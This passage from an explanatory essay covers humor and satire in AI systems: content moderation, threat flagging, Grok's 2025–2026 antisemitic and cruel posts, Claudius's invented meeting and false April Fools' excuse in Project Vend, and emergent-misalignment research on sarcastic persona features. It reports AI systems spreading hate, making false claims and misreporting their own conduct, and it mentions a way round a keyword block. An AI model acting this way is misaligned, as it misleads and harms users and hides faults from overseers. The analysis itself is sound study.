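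The published decisions in two later cases don't establish whether a person or a machine removed the post. In the Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire*, a user posted an invented X exchange on Instagram in July 2023. In the exchange, a fictional account praises the Ku Klux Klan and makes excuses for Hitler, and Musk replies, "Looking into this...." Meta removed the post under its rule against supporting dangerous organizations. The user explained that the post satirized Musk for engaging with extremists on his own platform. Meta's rules already allowed satire that attributes offensive statements to someone else to mock them, and the company restored the post after the Board asked about it.

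The other post put the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz on the poster for the film *Dumb and Dumber*, in which the two men grab each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed it in August 2024, during the presidential campaign, as a degrading sexual image. It later reversed the decision, explaining that pinching a nipple through clothing isn't sexual activity. The Oversight Board thought anyone would instantly recognize the picture as ordinary political satire, but Meta's explanation didn't rely on that. The same joke might have stayed down if the pose had counted as sexual.

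### Racist jokes that stayed up

The Oversight Board's February 2026 ruling, *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, is about the opposite error. In May 2025, a Facebook user in Brazil posted a clip from the comedy *The Hangover* in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Captions named the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and referred to boys rising in Brazilian football. The post's only description was a monkey emoji. In Ireland, someone replied to an Instagram video that condemned a racist incident. They wrote that they looked forward to "glorious fun" with people represented by monkey emojis, and added laughing faces.

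Meta's classifiers and human reviewers both erred in these cases. The classifiers identified the posts but took no action, and the reviewers left them up after users appealed. Twelve people had reported the first post and 62 had reported the second. Meta removed both only after the Oversight Board took up the cases.

Judging the parts of a post separately leads to both kinds of error. The Armenian meme contained hateful sentences but used them to criticize hatred. The Brazilian post combined a film clip, two football clubs and a monkey, all harmless on their own, into a racist insult. To understand it, a reader has to connect the monkey with the boys and know that racists have long compared Black people to monkeys. The joking tone makes the insult easier to miss and gives the person who posted it an excuse.

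Meta told the Board that language models now give a second opinion on some moderation decisions, mainly on posts that other systems have flagged for removal. The models weren't used in these two cases. A second opinion can prevent the removal of a satirical cartoon, but it won't catch a racist post that no system has flagged. In its April 2026 response to *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), Meta promised to use more advanced AI alongside its classifiers and human reviewers, because this AI adapts better to slang and to changing meanings of emojis. Meta gave no error rates for either kind of system.

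### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group among themselves, with affection or pride. As with sarcasm, the meaning doesn't depend on the words alone, and the speaker's identity matters even more. Chance and Chang audited how well eight language models handle posts that use slurs this way. Four were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation. They also tested Perspective, an older scoring tool that platforms are now replacing with language models.

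The audit used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the targeted group had judged each post, and in about 59 percent of posts a majority considered the slur reclaimed. The models' agreement with these majority judgments, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.10, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.30. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right about 59 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

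WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged as harmful all the posts that used reclaimed slurs and nearly all the derogatory ones. Its flags evidently depended on the slur and not on how people were using it. Its developers built it mainly to screen requests to chatbots, so the test fell outside its main use. A platform that used it to moderate posts would still silence people who had reclaimed a slur.

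The models did worst on the slur against Black people, where almost every model agreed with the community less often than expected by chance. They did best on the slur against women, which is commonly used in a reclaimed sense well beyond one community. Chance and Chang can't identify the cause, but in practice the mistakes would affect Black users more.

Telling ShieldGemma that reclaimed language doesn't break the policy helped less than it appeared to. The model's F1 score for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average estimate of the probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much of the gain therefore came from greater leniency toward slurs in general, which would let more abuse through. Definitions made two of the other models, Llama 3 and WildChat, less accurate.

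The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models. The community members assumed that the writer belonged to the group, but the task Chance and Chang describe for the models doesn't include that assumption. A model not told who was writing could reasonably judge the posts more harshly. Nearly half of the posts also came from DynaHate, a collection that people wrote partly to fool hate-speech detectors, so those posts may be harder to judge than ordinary ones. The models are from 2024 or earlier. A fairer test would give current models and community members the same information about the writer, then change only the writer's identity and see whether both groups' answers change.

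### Private jokes and the police

In January 2025, a student teacher at an elementary school in Washington, Illinois, was chatting online with a few friends while observing a class. A pupil closed the student teacher's laptop. When she logged back in, she told her friends what had happened and asked whether she should "shoot" him. The chat service alerted law enforcement, according to a school district email reported by WJBC. Nobody at the school had known about the message.

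Sheriff's deputies arrested her at the school for disorderly conduct. They concluded that she had written the message out of "exasperation" and was no threat, according to WAND's *Illinois student-teacher allegedly commented about shooting student*, but the district didn't let her return. The case spread again online in 2026. She spent the night in jail, according to Antipov's (2026) report on a Russian technology site, *1 шутка в Snapchat, 1 ночь в тюрьме*. Police said Snapchat had flagged the message and automatically passed it to the FBI, which alerted local officers. Snapchat says it uses both automated tools and human review, and none of these reports establishes whether an employee read the message first.

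Her friends presumably understood at once that she was joking, because they knew her and she had just told them about the laptop. The deputies reached the same conclusion after only an interview, but by then the flag had already led to an arrest. The district also objected to the words themselves, telling parents that it wouldn't tolerate threatening language. Better software could have recognized that she didn't mean to shoot anyone, but the joke would still have been unacceptable to her employer.

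People can also take a private joke out of context without help from software. ProPublica describes a Tennessee boy who used an AI video app to make a friend appear to threaten a school shooting, then sent the video to about ten friends on Snapchat. His father made him delete it that evening, but another student had already copied it.

Some schools use software to monitor students' messages. In August 2025, the Associated Press reported on a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Her school's software, Gaggle, flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. She spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive told the AP that the school should have treated the message as a chance to teach her rather than as a police matter.

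The AP also obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including more than 200 from homework.

### Why most flags would be jokes

False alarms are common even with accurate software because real threats are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that people send a million private messages mentioning shooting or killing, of which 100 are real threats and the rest are jokes or exaggerations. If the software performed as GPT-4.1 did on the YouTube comments, flagging 84 percent of harmful messages and 3.8 percent of harmless ones, it would flag 84 real threats and about 38,000 harmless messages.

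It would flag 84 of the 100 real threats and miss 16. It would also flag about 38,000 of the 999,900 jokes. In general:

share of flags that are real = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of messages that are real threats, c is the share of threats that the software catches, and f is the share of harmless messages that it flags. In the example, roughly one in 450 flags is a real threat. With the same error rates, GPT-4.1 was right in 89 percent of its flags on YouTube, because more than a quarter of the comments there were harmful.

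For even half of the flagged messages to be real threats, the software could flag only 84 of the 999,900 jokes, or about one in 12,000. No model in Muminovic's study came close to that rate. Human review helps, but at a minute per flag, reviewers would need more than 600 hours to find the 84 threats, and a reviewer who has just dismissed several hundred jokes might well dismiss a real threat too.

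The proportions in Lawrence were much better than in this example. Gaggle also looks for signs of self-harm and other problems, which are more common among students than plans for an attack, so a larger share of its flags should be real.

Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of how rare threats are on Snapchat. In the second half of 2025, content that broke its rule on threats and violence made up 0.00233 percent of views, or about one in 43,000. Users filed about 1.09 million reports under that rule, and Snap took action in about 154,000 cases, or 14 percent. Whether Snap acted on a report doesn't show whether the post was a real threat or a joke, because people also report posts out of anger or under the wrong rule, and a joking threat may still break the rules.

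Automated detection led to another 44,000 actions against threats and violence. Snap doesn't publish how many of the messages its software flagged led to no action, or how many it passed to the police, so outsiders can't calculate the figure that mattered most to the student teacher.

The example also suggests a different use for such software. If only one flag in 450 is real, a flag is a poor reason to arrest anyone, but it may be reason enough for a school counselor to ask a student what a message meant. There would be just as many false positives, but each would do far less harm.

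### Satire as advice

A search engine that writes its own answers can do harm by presenting a joke as real advice. In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes above the search results, across the United States. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of absurd advice. One answer took its advice from an old Reddit joke and recommended mixing nontoxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day, based on an article in The Onion, a satirical publication.

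The system had treated jokes as sincere assertions. A model could probably have recognized either joke if someone had asked whether the text was one. Here its task was to answer a question from the pages the search engine had found, and it apparently didn't check whether they were meant seriously. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained that hardly anyone had seriously asked how many rocks to eat, so there was little genuine material on the subject. A geology software company had also republished the Onion article on its website. Readers of The Onion expect satire, but the reprint appeared among serious pages about rocks.

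Google responded by limiting satirical and humorous pages in AI Overviews, relying less on forum posts when they could produce misleading advice, and improving its detection of nonsensical questions. These changes mostly keep jokes away from the model or stop it from answering, so they don't require it to get better at recognizing satire.

Google has kept the feature and greatly expanded it, reporting more than two billion monthly users by July 2025. But the problem hadn't entirely disappeared. In April 2025, the BBC reported that Google's AI was presenting an old April Fools' story as fact. The story, from a local news site in Wales, said the town of Cwmbran held a world record for its density of roundabouts. A filter that blocked known satirical websites would have let the story through, because the site normally publishes real news.

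## Incidents with joking and provocative personas

Google's AI Overviews repeated other people's jokes as facts. Other systems have made false or offensive statements jokingly, or have later explained such statements as jokes. In these cases, the system's *persona*, the character and tone that its developer instructs or trains it to keep up, may contribute to the bad output. Two cases from 2025, a series of antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok and a small shop run by Anthropic's Claude, are unusually informative because the companies published their own accounts.

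### Grok in July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI wanted its chatbot Grok to be funny from the start. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) promised "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", asked people who hate humor not to use it, and said Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other systems reject. Musk promised an "edgy" truth-teller, according to The New Arab. Grok talks to people in private chats and also replies publicly on the social network X.

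This persona was more than a year and a half old when the trouble began. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). The claims had to be substantiated, according to Fortune (2025), but in the same prompt xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased.

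On July 8, 2025, Grok identified a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg" and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. It added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say," CBS News reported. NBC News traced the image and found that the person's name tag read "Nielsen", according to Ami Magazine's *Shock Grok* (2025). When users asked about the surname, Grok called its remark "a cheeky nod to the pattern-noticing meme", then claimed that people with Jewish surnames keep turning up in anti-white activism. Asked who could best deal with this, it named Adolf Hitler, saying he would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively". It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. Grok later described its use of the name as "pure satire", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*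 (2025).

The posts are written like jokes, with a catchphrase, a video-game villain and, in one reply, a mock rating "on a scale of bagel to full Shabbat". But they also make factual claims about a particular woman and about Jews in general, and Grok repeated the claim about Jews when users asked what it had meant.

### The instructions that xAI blamed

xAI deleted posts and froze Grok's public account that evening, though people could still use the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. On Friday the company apologized for "horrific behavior" and blamed an update containing "deprecated code", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. The code had added old instructions to Grok's prompt for 16 hours.

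The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the part of the statement that explains how xAI found the cause. Its engineers ran ablations, tests that leave out part of a system to see what changes, and traced the posts to three instructions:

1. Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
2. Grok should understand a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect them in its response.
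3. Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging, and not repeat information already in the post.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The company singled out the instruction to follow the user's tone and context. An instruction that leads Grok to chat amiably about tomatoes below a gardening post also leads it to write antisemitic replies below a post by an antisemite.

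Matching a group's tone is a large part of joking with it, so the instruction to match tone was a reasonable way to make Grok funnier. But a person joking with a group also has to judge which jokes to join in with, and xAI's tests suggest that the instruction overrode that judgment in Grok. Of the three lines, only the one about offending people is an instruction to be provocative, and the other two would suit a shopping assistant.

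xAI's explanation is plausible, but the statement gives no figures from the tests. It also doesn't blame the public instruction about politically incorrect claims, which was a separate line. Reporters at The New York Times tested Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the July prompt, which included the line about political incorrectness, it gave an answer. The public instructions therefore affected Grok's political answers even without the old code, though the test doesn't show that they would have produced praise for Hitler.

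xAI removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it. It released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, but the joke name soon returned. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. Like AI Overviews with the rocks, the model had taken something from a joking context as information. xAI then told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions, as a second post by Willison (2025) shows. It also removed the line about political incorrectness and one that gave Grok a "fantastic" dry sense of humor, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*.

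Turkey took the firmest official action in July, over different posts. Users there accused Grok of insulting President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Authorities opened a criminal investigation, and a court restricted access to Grok's content, eWeek reported.

### Insults on request

In March 2026, X users began asking Grok for "vulgar", unrestrained comments, including football fans who wanted them about rival clubs. One reply blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died, although a 2016 inquest had concluded that the fans were not responsible. A request about Manchester United brought up the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight of the club's players. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts about religion and soccer* describes both incidents. Sky News reports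 that Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox stadium disaster after an account with Celtic branding told it not to hold back about the club. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) also reports profane and racist replies about Islam and Hinduism.

Users had asked for a kind of roast, but the person mocked at a roast has agreed to take part. These replies hurt the families of the dead most, and for them the violation could hardly be benign. The joking tone was obvious, since users had asked for it. Grok's error was about what is acceptable, so clearer signals that it was joking would not have helped. The Hillsborough reply also repeated a false accusation, which readers may believe even if they know the insult is exaggerated.

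When users complained about the Hillsborough post, Grok replied that the post wasn't hate speech under British law, which protects characteristics such as race and religion, LBC reported. That defense doesn't address whether the post was cruel or untrue, and it wouldn't cover the replies about Islam and Hinduism.

The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible", and the communications regulator, Ofcom, was aware of them. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, and in extreme cases ask a court to block a site. The March reports mention no penalty. An X representative later told members of Parliament that the posts were "unacceptable" and that the company was working on "robust guardrails", according to Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026).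 Sky News had already noticed that some requests for "vulgar" comments got no reply, perhaps because xAI had blocked certain terms. If so, users could probably avoid the block by asking for a "savage" comment instead.

### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, an AI safety firm, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Its prompt described it as "a digital agent" and included an instruction to be concise, but none to be funny. Most of the humor came from the customers, who were Anthropic employees trying to make it misbehave. One employee's lighthearted request for a tungsten cube started a craze for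 metal cubes, which Claudius sold at a loss.

On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who doesn't exist. When a real Andon employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier. Overnight it claimed to have signed the contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

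It was April Fool's Day, and Claudius then explained the episode as a joke. Its notes record a meeting at which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to the employees and went back to normal. No such meeting took place, and nobody had played a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or ended it. It concedes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, since Claudius had been told that it was using email when it was using Slack.

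The invented meeting and the emails to security suggest that Claudius's messages about the Simpsons' address and the blazer were errors. Someone who saw only those messages would probably take them for deadpan humor, and customers could not tell from Claudius's tone whether it was joking.

### A joke offered afterward as an excuse

Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* says that Claudius got out of the situation by lying to employees. That may be too strong, because a liar believes that what they say is false, and Claudius's own notes contained the same story it told the employees. It may have invented the meeting and then relied on the invention. Claudius also shifted responsibility to others by claiming that they had played a joke on it, rather than that it had been joking.

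The excuse was false and sincerely asserted, whether or not it was a lie. A joke isn't dishonest when listeners can tell that the speaker doesn't mean it, but "I was only joking" is a serious claim about what the speaker was doing earlier, and it can be true or false. It also comes too late to help anyone who has already believed the original statement. A customer who had waited by the door for a man in a blazer would already have wasted that time.

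Grok handled this better in an early example. In 2023 it gave joke instructions for making cocaine, but added in the same answer that it was "just kidding" and that making the drug is illegal and dangerous, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's AI startup xAI unveils Grok, its first generative AI chatbot*. Readers could discount the instructions before acting on them. Company rules that exempt jokes from honesty requirements need to depend on whether readers can tell something is a joke when they read it, or a model could excuse any falsehood by later calling it a joke.

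One way to test such an excuse is to ask the speaker about the remark seriously and see whether they defend it. Someone who made an ironic remark about a surname will normally say they don't believe it. Grok called its remark "cheeky" but insisted in the same reply that the pattern was real. "MechaHitler" is slightly more plausible as satire because the name comes from a video game villain, but satire criticizes something, and Grok used the name while praising Hitler.

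A false excuse can also hide a fault from the people who have to fix it. Anthropic's staff could reject the April Fool's story because they would have made any such modification themselves. An ordinary shop's customers, and perhaps its owner, might have believed the story and kept using a system that had just invented a supplier's employee, a contract signing and a meeting.

### Sarcastic characters inside a model

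Experiments on training suggest one possible link between a joking manner and bad conduct. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Training on bad advice has the same effect. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), someone asks for ten quick ways to make money. GPT-4o first suggests freelance work, but a version trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance first suggests robbing a bank.

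Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second program that approximates one layer's list of numbers (its activations) as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They then worked in four steps:

1. They put 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after the bad training and calculated how much the average activity of each feature had changed.
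2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They turned each of these features up or down artificially to see whether the answers changed.
4. They interpreted the ten most effective features by looking at the texts that activated them most.

The third step, called steering, tests whether a feature helps cause the behavior or merely accompanies it. It changes the activations directly:

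h′ = h + αd

Here h is the list of activations, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. A positive α turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down. The researchers limited the strength so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent.

The most effective feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down made the badly trained models behave better. Six of the other nine features were at least loosely related to sarcasm. One responded to satirical bad advice, another to sarcastic descriptions of what not to do, and a third to scathing reviews.

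Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and that the easiest way for it to reproduce bad advice is to strengthen a character who would give it. As a rough illustration, suppose the model starts with 98 percent of its weight on a helpful mechanic, who gives terrible advice 1 percent of the time, and 2 percent on a sarcastic one, who gives it 90 percent of the time. After one terrible answer, the sarcastic mechanic's share rises to about 65 percent (0.018 against 0.0098 for the helpful one). After two, it is over 99 percent. Strengthening the character also strengthens its other traits, including its views on robbing banks.

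The details fit this account. Models trained on absurdly wrong advice had more active sarcasm features and gave more satirical answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. After training that rewarded bad answers, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. The effect was also easy to reverse, as training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misbehavior of the model trained on insecure code.

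Wang and colleagues trained models on bad advice and found sarcasm, but a critic of joking personas has to show the reverse, that sarcasm leads to bad advice. Steering provides part of that evidence, as does the finding that, in ordinary chats, the three main sarcasm features respond most strongly to instructions to be a sarcastic assistant. But steering strengthens a feature as far as possible without breaking the model, and a request for a witty reply may activate it much less.

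Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the work on four open models, which makes it possible to compare sarcasm with more sinister characters. The table shows the highest share of misaligned answers that they got by turning up one feature in a well-behaved model:

| Model | Model's strongest feature | Sarcasm or parody feature |
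|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful "jailbreak" persona: 62% | Sarcastic asides: 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Moralizing about gender: 35% | Sarcastic praise: 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise: 25% | Irreverent parody: 9% |

Features picked at random almost never had an effect, averaging 0.2 percent or less in the three models with reported figures. Sarcasm therefore has an effect, but a much smaller one than villainy. Some of the misaligned answers may also have been jokes. Wang and colleagues' grader put satirical answers in a separate category, but Vetter and colleagues' judge scored answers only on coherence and fit with human values. A clear, sarcastic recommendation to rob a bank could therefore count as misaligned.

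A less businesslike tone isn't enough by itself to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that bad training also weakens features tied to the model's usual helpful manner. Turning down the most important of these made answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical". But many of these features had little power to make a well-behaved model misbehave, although turning them up helped repair a misaligned one.

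Nobody has published such measurements for Grok or Claudius. xAI attributed Grok's posts to a change in instructions, not to training on bad answers. Instructions can also activate persona features, so the mechanism could apply to Grok. But the instruction to match other people's posts explains much of what happened without that mechanism.

### How much the incidents say about tone

News reports of joking chatbots that misbehave can't show how often joking chatbots misbehave, because nobody reports the ones that don't. Even a high proportion of joking assistants among reported incidents may not be evidence against joking. If eight in ten assistants joked, one would expect eight in ten reported incidents to involve a joking assistant even if tone made no difference.

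Grok is also more visible than most chatbots, since it posts its replies where journalists and offended users can find them. An equally nasty joke in a private chat may never reach anyone else. Incident databases don't correct for this. OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (2026), a database entry with an AI-written summary, cites public outrage, government condemnation and a complaint from Liverpool. An incident that provoked none of these would be less likely to have an entry.

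A company that wants a provocative persona may also choose weaker safeguards, which could explain both the tone and the incidents. Grok 4 refused far fewer one-sided jokes than the other models in Kim and colleagues' audit. Some of Grok's incidents had little to do with humor, such as its unsupported claims in May 2025 about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Project Vend doesn't fit the claim about tone either, because the model that made the false statements had no joking persona, and the joke appeared only as an explanation for them.

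Changing the tone while keeping the model the same gives better evidence. Dogra and colleagues had their six models complete the Reddit jokes again in the style of 50 famous comedians, such as Bob Hope and Robin Williams. On average, the share of jokes that trained classifiers labeled stereotyped rose from 55 to 59 percent, and the share they labeled toxic rose from 71 to 76 percent. When a language model did the labeling, the stereotyped share rose by only one percentage point and the toxic share by about five. These increases are small, and the starting figures were already high. The study also compares ordinary jokes with jokes in comedians' styles, so it doesn't show what happens when an assistant that normally gives plain answers starts joking.

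xAI's tests are the closest thing to such an experiment on a real product, and they count against particular instructions more than against wit. Grok had been witty since 2023, but the antisemitic posts came within days of new instructions. To separate the causes, xAI or an outside tester could run the same model on the same threads with a playful tone, with permission to offend, with the instruction to match the user, and with each combination of these. If xAI is right, the playful tone alone should do little harm, while matching should do a lot in hostile threads and almost none elsewhere.

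Later results suggest that Grok doesn't always follow a user's lead. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six systems on whether Nazism was evil, scoring full condemnation as 10. Grok scored 10 at every turn, even with a user who said that history judges the Nazis "way too harshly". However, the question was serious, whereas much of Grok's hateful output in July 2025 came in replies to posts that invited a joke.

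## Studies of users and company rules on joking assistants

People may trust a joking assistant more than a plain one whose answers are just as good. The extra trust would help people who trust the plain one too little and harm people who already trust it too much. Researchers know something about how people react to a machine's jokes and irony, but much less about whether the jokes change what people believe or do.

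### The same words from a person and a machine

*A funny companion* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) tested whether a joke works differently when people think a machine is telling it. The researchers showed 90 Chinese puns to 57 native Mandarin speakers. They told one group that the puns came from an AI companion and the other that they came from a person, though a prepared program sent them all. Each pun twists a familiar four-character idiom. One set-up is "The heart of a turtle is shaped like an arrow," and the punchline is an idiom about longing to go home, because the words for "turtle" and "return" sound the same. Participants had up to ten seconds to guess each idiom before it appeared, and then rated how funny the joke was from 1 to 5.

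The AI group found the puns at least as funny as the human group did. On average, they rated the puns 1.94 points above ordinary sentences that led to the same idioms, compared with 1.63 points in the human group. This difference could be due to chance. Knowing the source seems to matter more when people want sympathy. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt better heard by an AI's replies to their problems than by a person's, but no longer did once they learned who had written each reply.

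*Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) reports a different result for irony. In the study, 59 people read short exchanges in which someone says, for example, "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the reply "You eat so healthily!" In the literal version, the first speaker has eaten salad. The researchers told 30 participants that a person had written the replies and the other 29 that an AI companion had. Afterward, participants classified each reply that didn't fit as irony, a misunderstanding, politeness or something else.

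Each participant read 40 ironic replies. On average, the human group called 28 irony and 6 misunderstandings, while the AI group called 22 irony and 16 misunderstandings. The words were identical, so the AI group must have relied on what they thought of AI. That is sensible, because AI systems do misunderstand people, and nothing else in the exchange showed whether this one had. A sarcastic assistant therefore has to signal its sarcasm more clearly than a sarcastic friend would. However, the participants were reading other people's conversations, and they might recognize irony more often in an assistant whose habits they knew.

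### What the brain recordings add

In both experiments, participants wore caps of electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity. The researchers measured how much the voltage changed when a line was a pun or ironic, compared with its ordinary or literal version. The table gives the average change in microvolts:

| Signal | Time after the key word | Usual interpretation | From a person | From an AI |
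|---|---|---|---|---|
| N400, for puns | 0.3–0.9 seconds | Effort to fit an unexpected word to its context | −1.31 | −0.26 |
| Late positive potential, for puns | 1.0–1.8 seconds | Emotional response and evaluation | 0.27 | 2.68 |
| P200, for irony | 0.15–0.3 seconds | First detection of a mismatch | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| P600, for irony | 0.45–0.9 seconds | Rejecting the literal meaning and finding the intended one | 0.62 | 0.35 |

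Rao and colleagues think participants expected little of the AI's puns, put less effort into working them out, and then reacted more strongly when the puns turned out well. But the late response to the AI's puns grew as the session went on, which doesn't fit this account, because surprise should fade after a few dozen successful puns. Novelty and attention also affect the late response, so a larger one doesn't show that people enjoyed the AI's jokes more.

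For irony, the researchers conclude that people take only a partial "intentional stance" toward AI: they are less ready to explain its remarks by what it believes and wants. The answers about fried chicken support this better than the brain recordings do. The researchers interpret the smaller P600 in the AI group as a sign that readers did less to work out an intended meaning. But within that group, people who considered chatbots more trustworthy also had a smaller P600, which the researchers interpret as a sign of easier understanding. Checking whether those readers also called more of the replies ironic would help decide between the two interpretations.

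The signals are also less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the main calculations treat readings from dozens of electrodes on one head as nearly independent observations. In the pun study, both differences still appeared in more cautious calculations, with p-values of about 0.02.

Neither experiment shows that jokes make people trust an assistant. The researchers asked about trust in chatbots generally, and the AI group answered before reading any jokes or irony. The trust these people already had was associated with how their brains responded.

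### Liking an assistant and relying on it

*Can a Funny Chatbot Make a Difference?* (2024) tested humor's effect on exercise by comparing a joking health chatbot, a version that didn't joke, and no chatbot at all. Step counts rose among people with the joking chatbot and didn't change in the other two groups. The statistics imply that the two chatbot groups had only about 42 people combined. These people noticed the humor, since which chatbot they had accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in how funny they found it.

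Walking more is good for most people, so the humor probably helped here. But the experiment measured persuasion, and humor may also make a chatbot more persuasive when it is wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that two assistants each answer the same 100 questions, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and differ only in tone:

| | Plain assistant | Playful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that users accept (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
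| Wrong answers that users accept (of 20) | 10 | 15 |

Users accept 87 of the playful assistant's answers and 74 of the plain one's, so a survey would probably find that they trust the playful one more. They act on eight more correct answers and five more wrong ones. The extra correct answers are worth the extra errors for film recommendations, but clearly not for drug doses. Users are also worse at telling the playful assistant's good answers from its bad ones. They accept 80 percent of the plain assistant's correct answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. For the playful assistant, the rates are 90 and 75 percent, a gap of 15 points.

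Researchers who want to know whether users' trust in a joking assistant is deserved have to include wrong answers and count how often people accept them. A questionnaire can't replace this, because people may enjoy an assistant's company and still check everything it tells them. The design of *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment on flattery, would also suit humor. Half of its 100 participants did a task with the standard ChatGPT and half with a version built to flatter them. The researchers recorded how participants behaved over three assignments and how much trust they reported before and after. Replacing the flattery with jokes and adding errors at a known rate would let researchers measure how much people like the assistant separately from whether they rely on it correctly.

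The same problem affects studies of forgiveness. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026), people sort boxes with a simulated robot that makes a mistake and then apologizes, either plainly or with a joke. They rate how much they trust it and say whether they would use it again. A joke might well make them more forgiving, but it doesn't make the robot's next mistake less likely. If the robot kept making mistakes at a known rate, researchers could count how often people checked its work after each kind of apology.

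The kind of joke may matter as well. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of five versions of a film-recommending chatbot built on GPT-4o. Three versions each used a different style of humor (aggressive, friendly or self-deprecating), the fourth was serious, and the fifth was the control. A chatbot that makes fun of its own mistakes could seem both more likable and less competent, and averaging the three humor styles would hide this.

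Comparing so many versions takes many participants. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that correct themselves, had 120 participants in three groups. That gave it an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (about 9 percent of the variation in people's answers). An experiment of this size could easily miss a smaller effect of a joking tone on reliance, though even a small effect would matter for an assistant with millions of users.

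### What the companies' rules allow

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its models, describes the character and conduct it wants from them. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, which "both speakers know" are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. The examples include persuasive essays, role-play, and lies the user has asked for. A joke also fits this description if the listener knows it is a joke.

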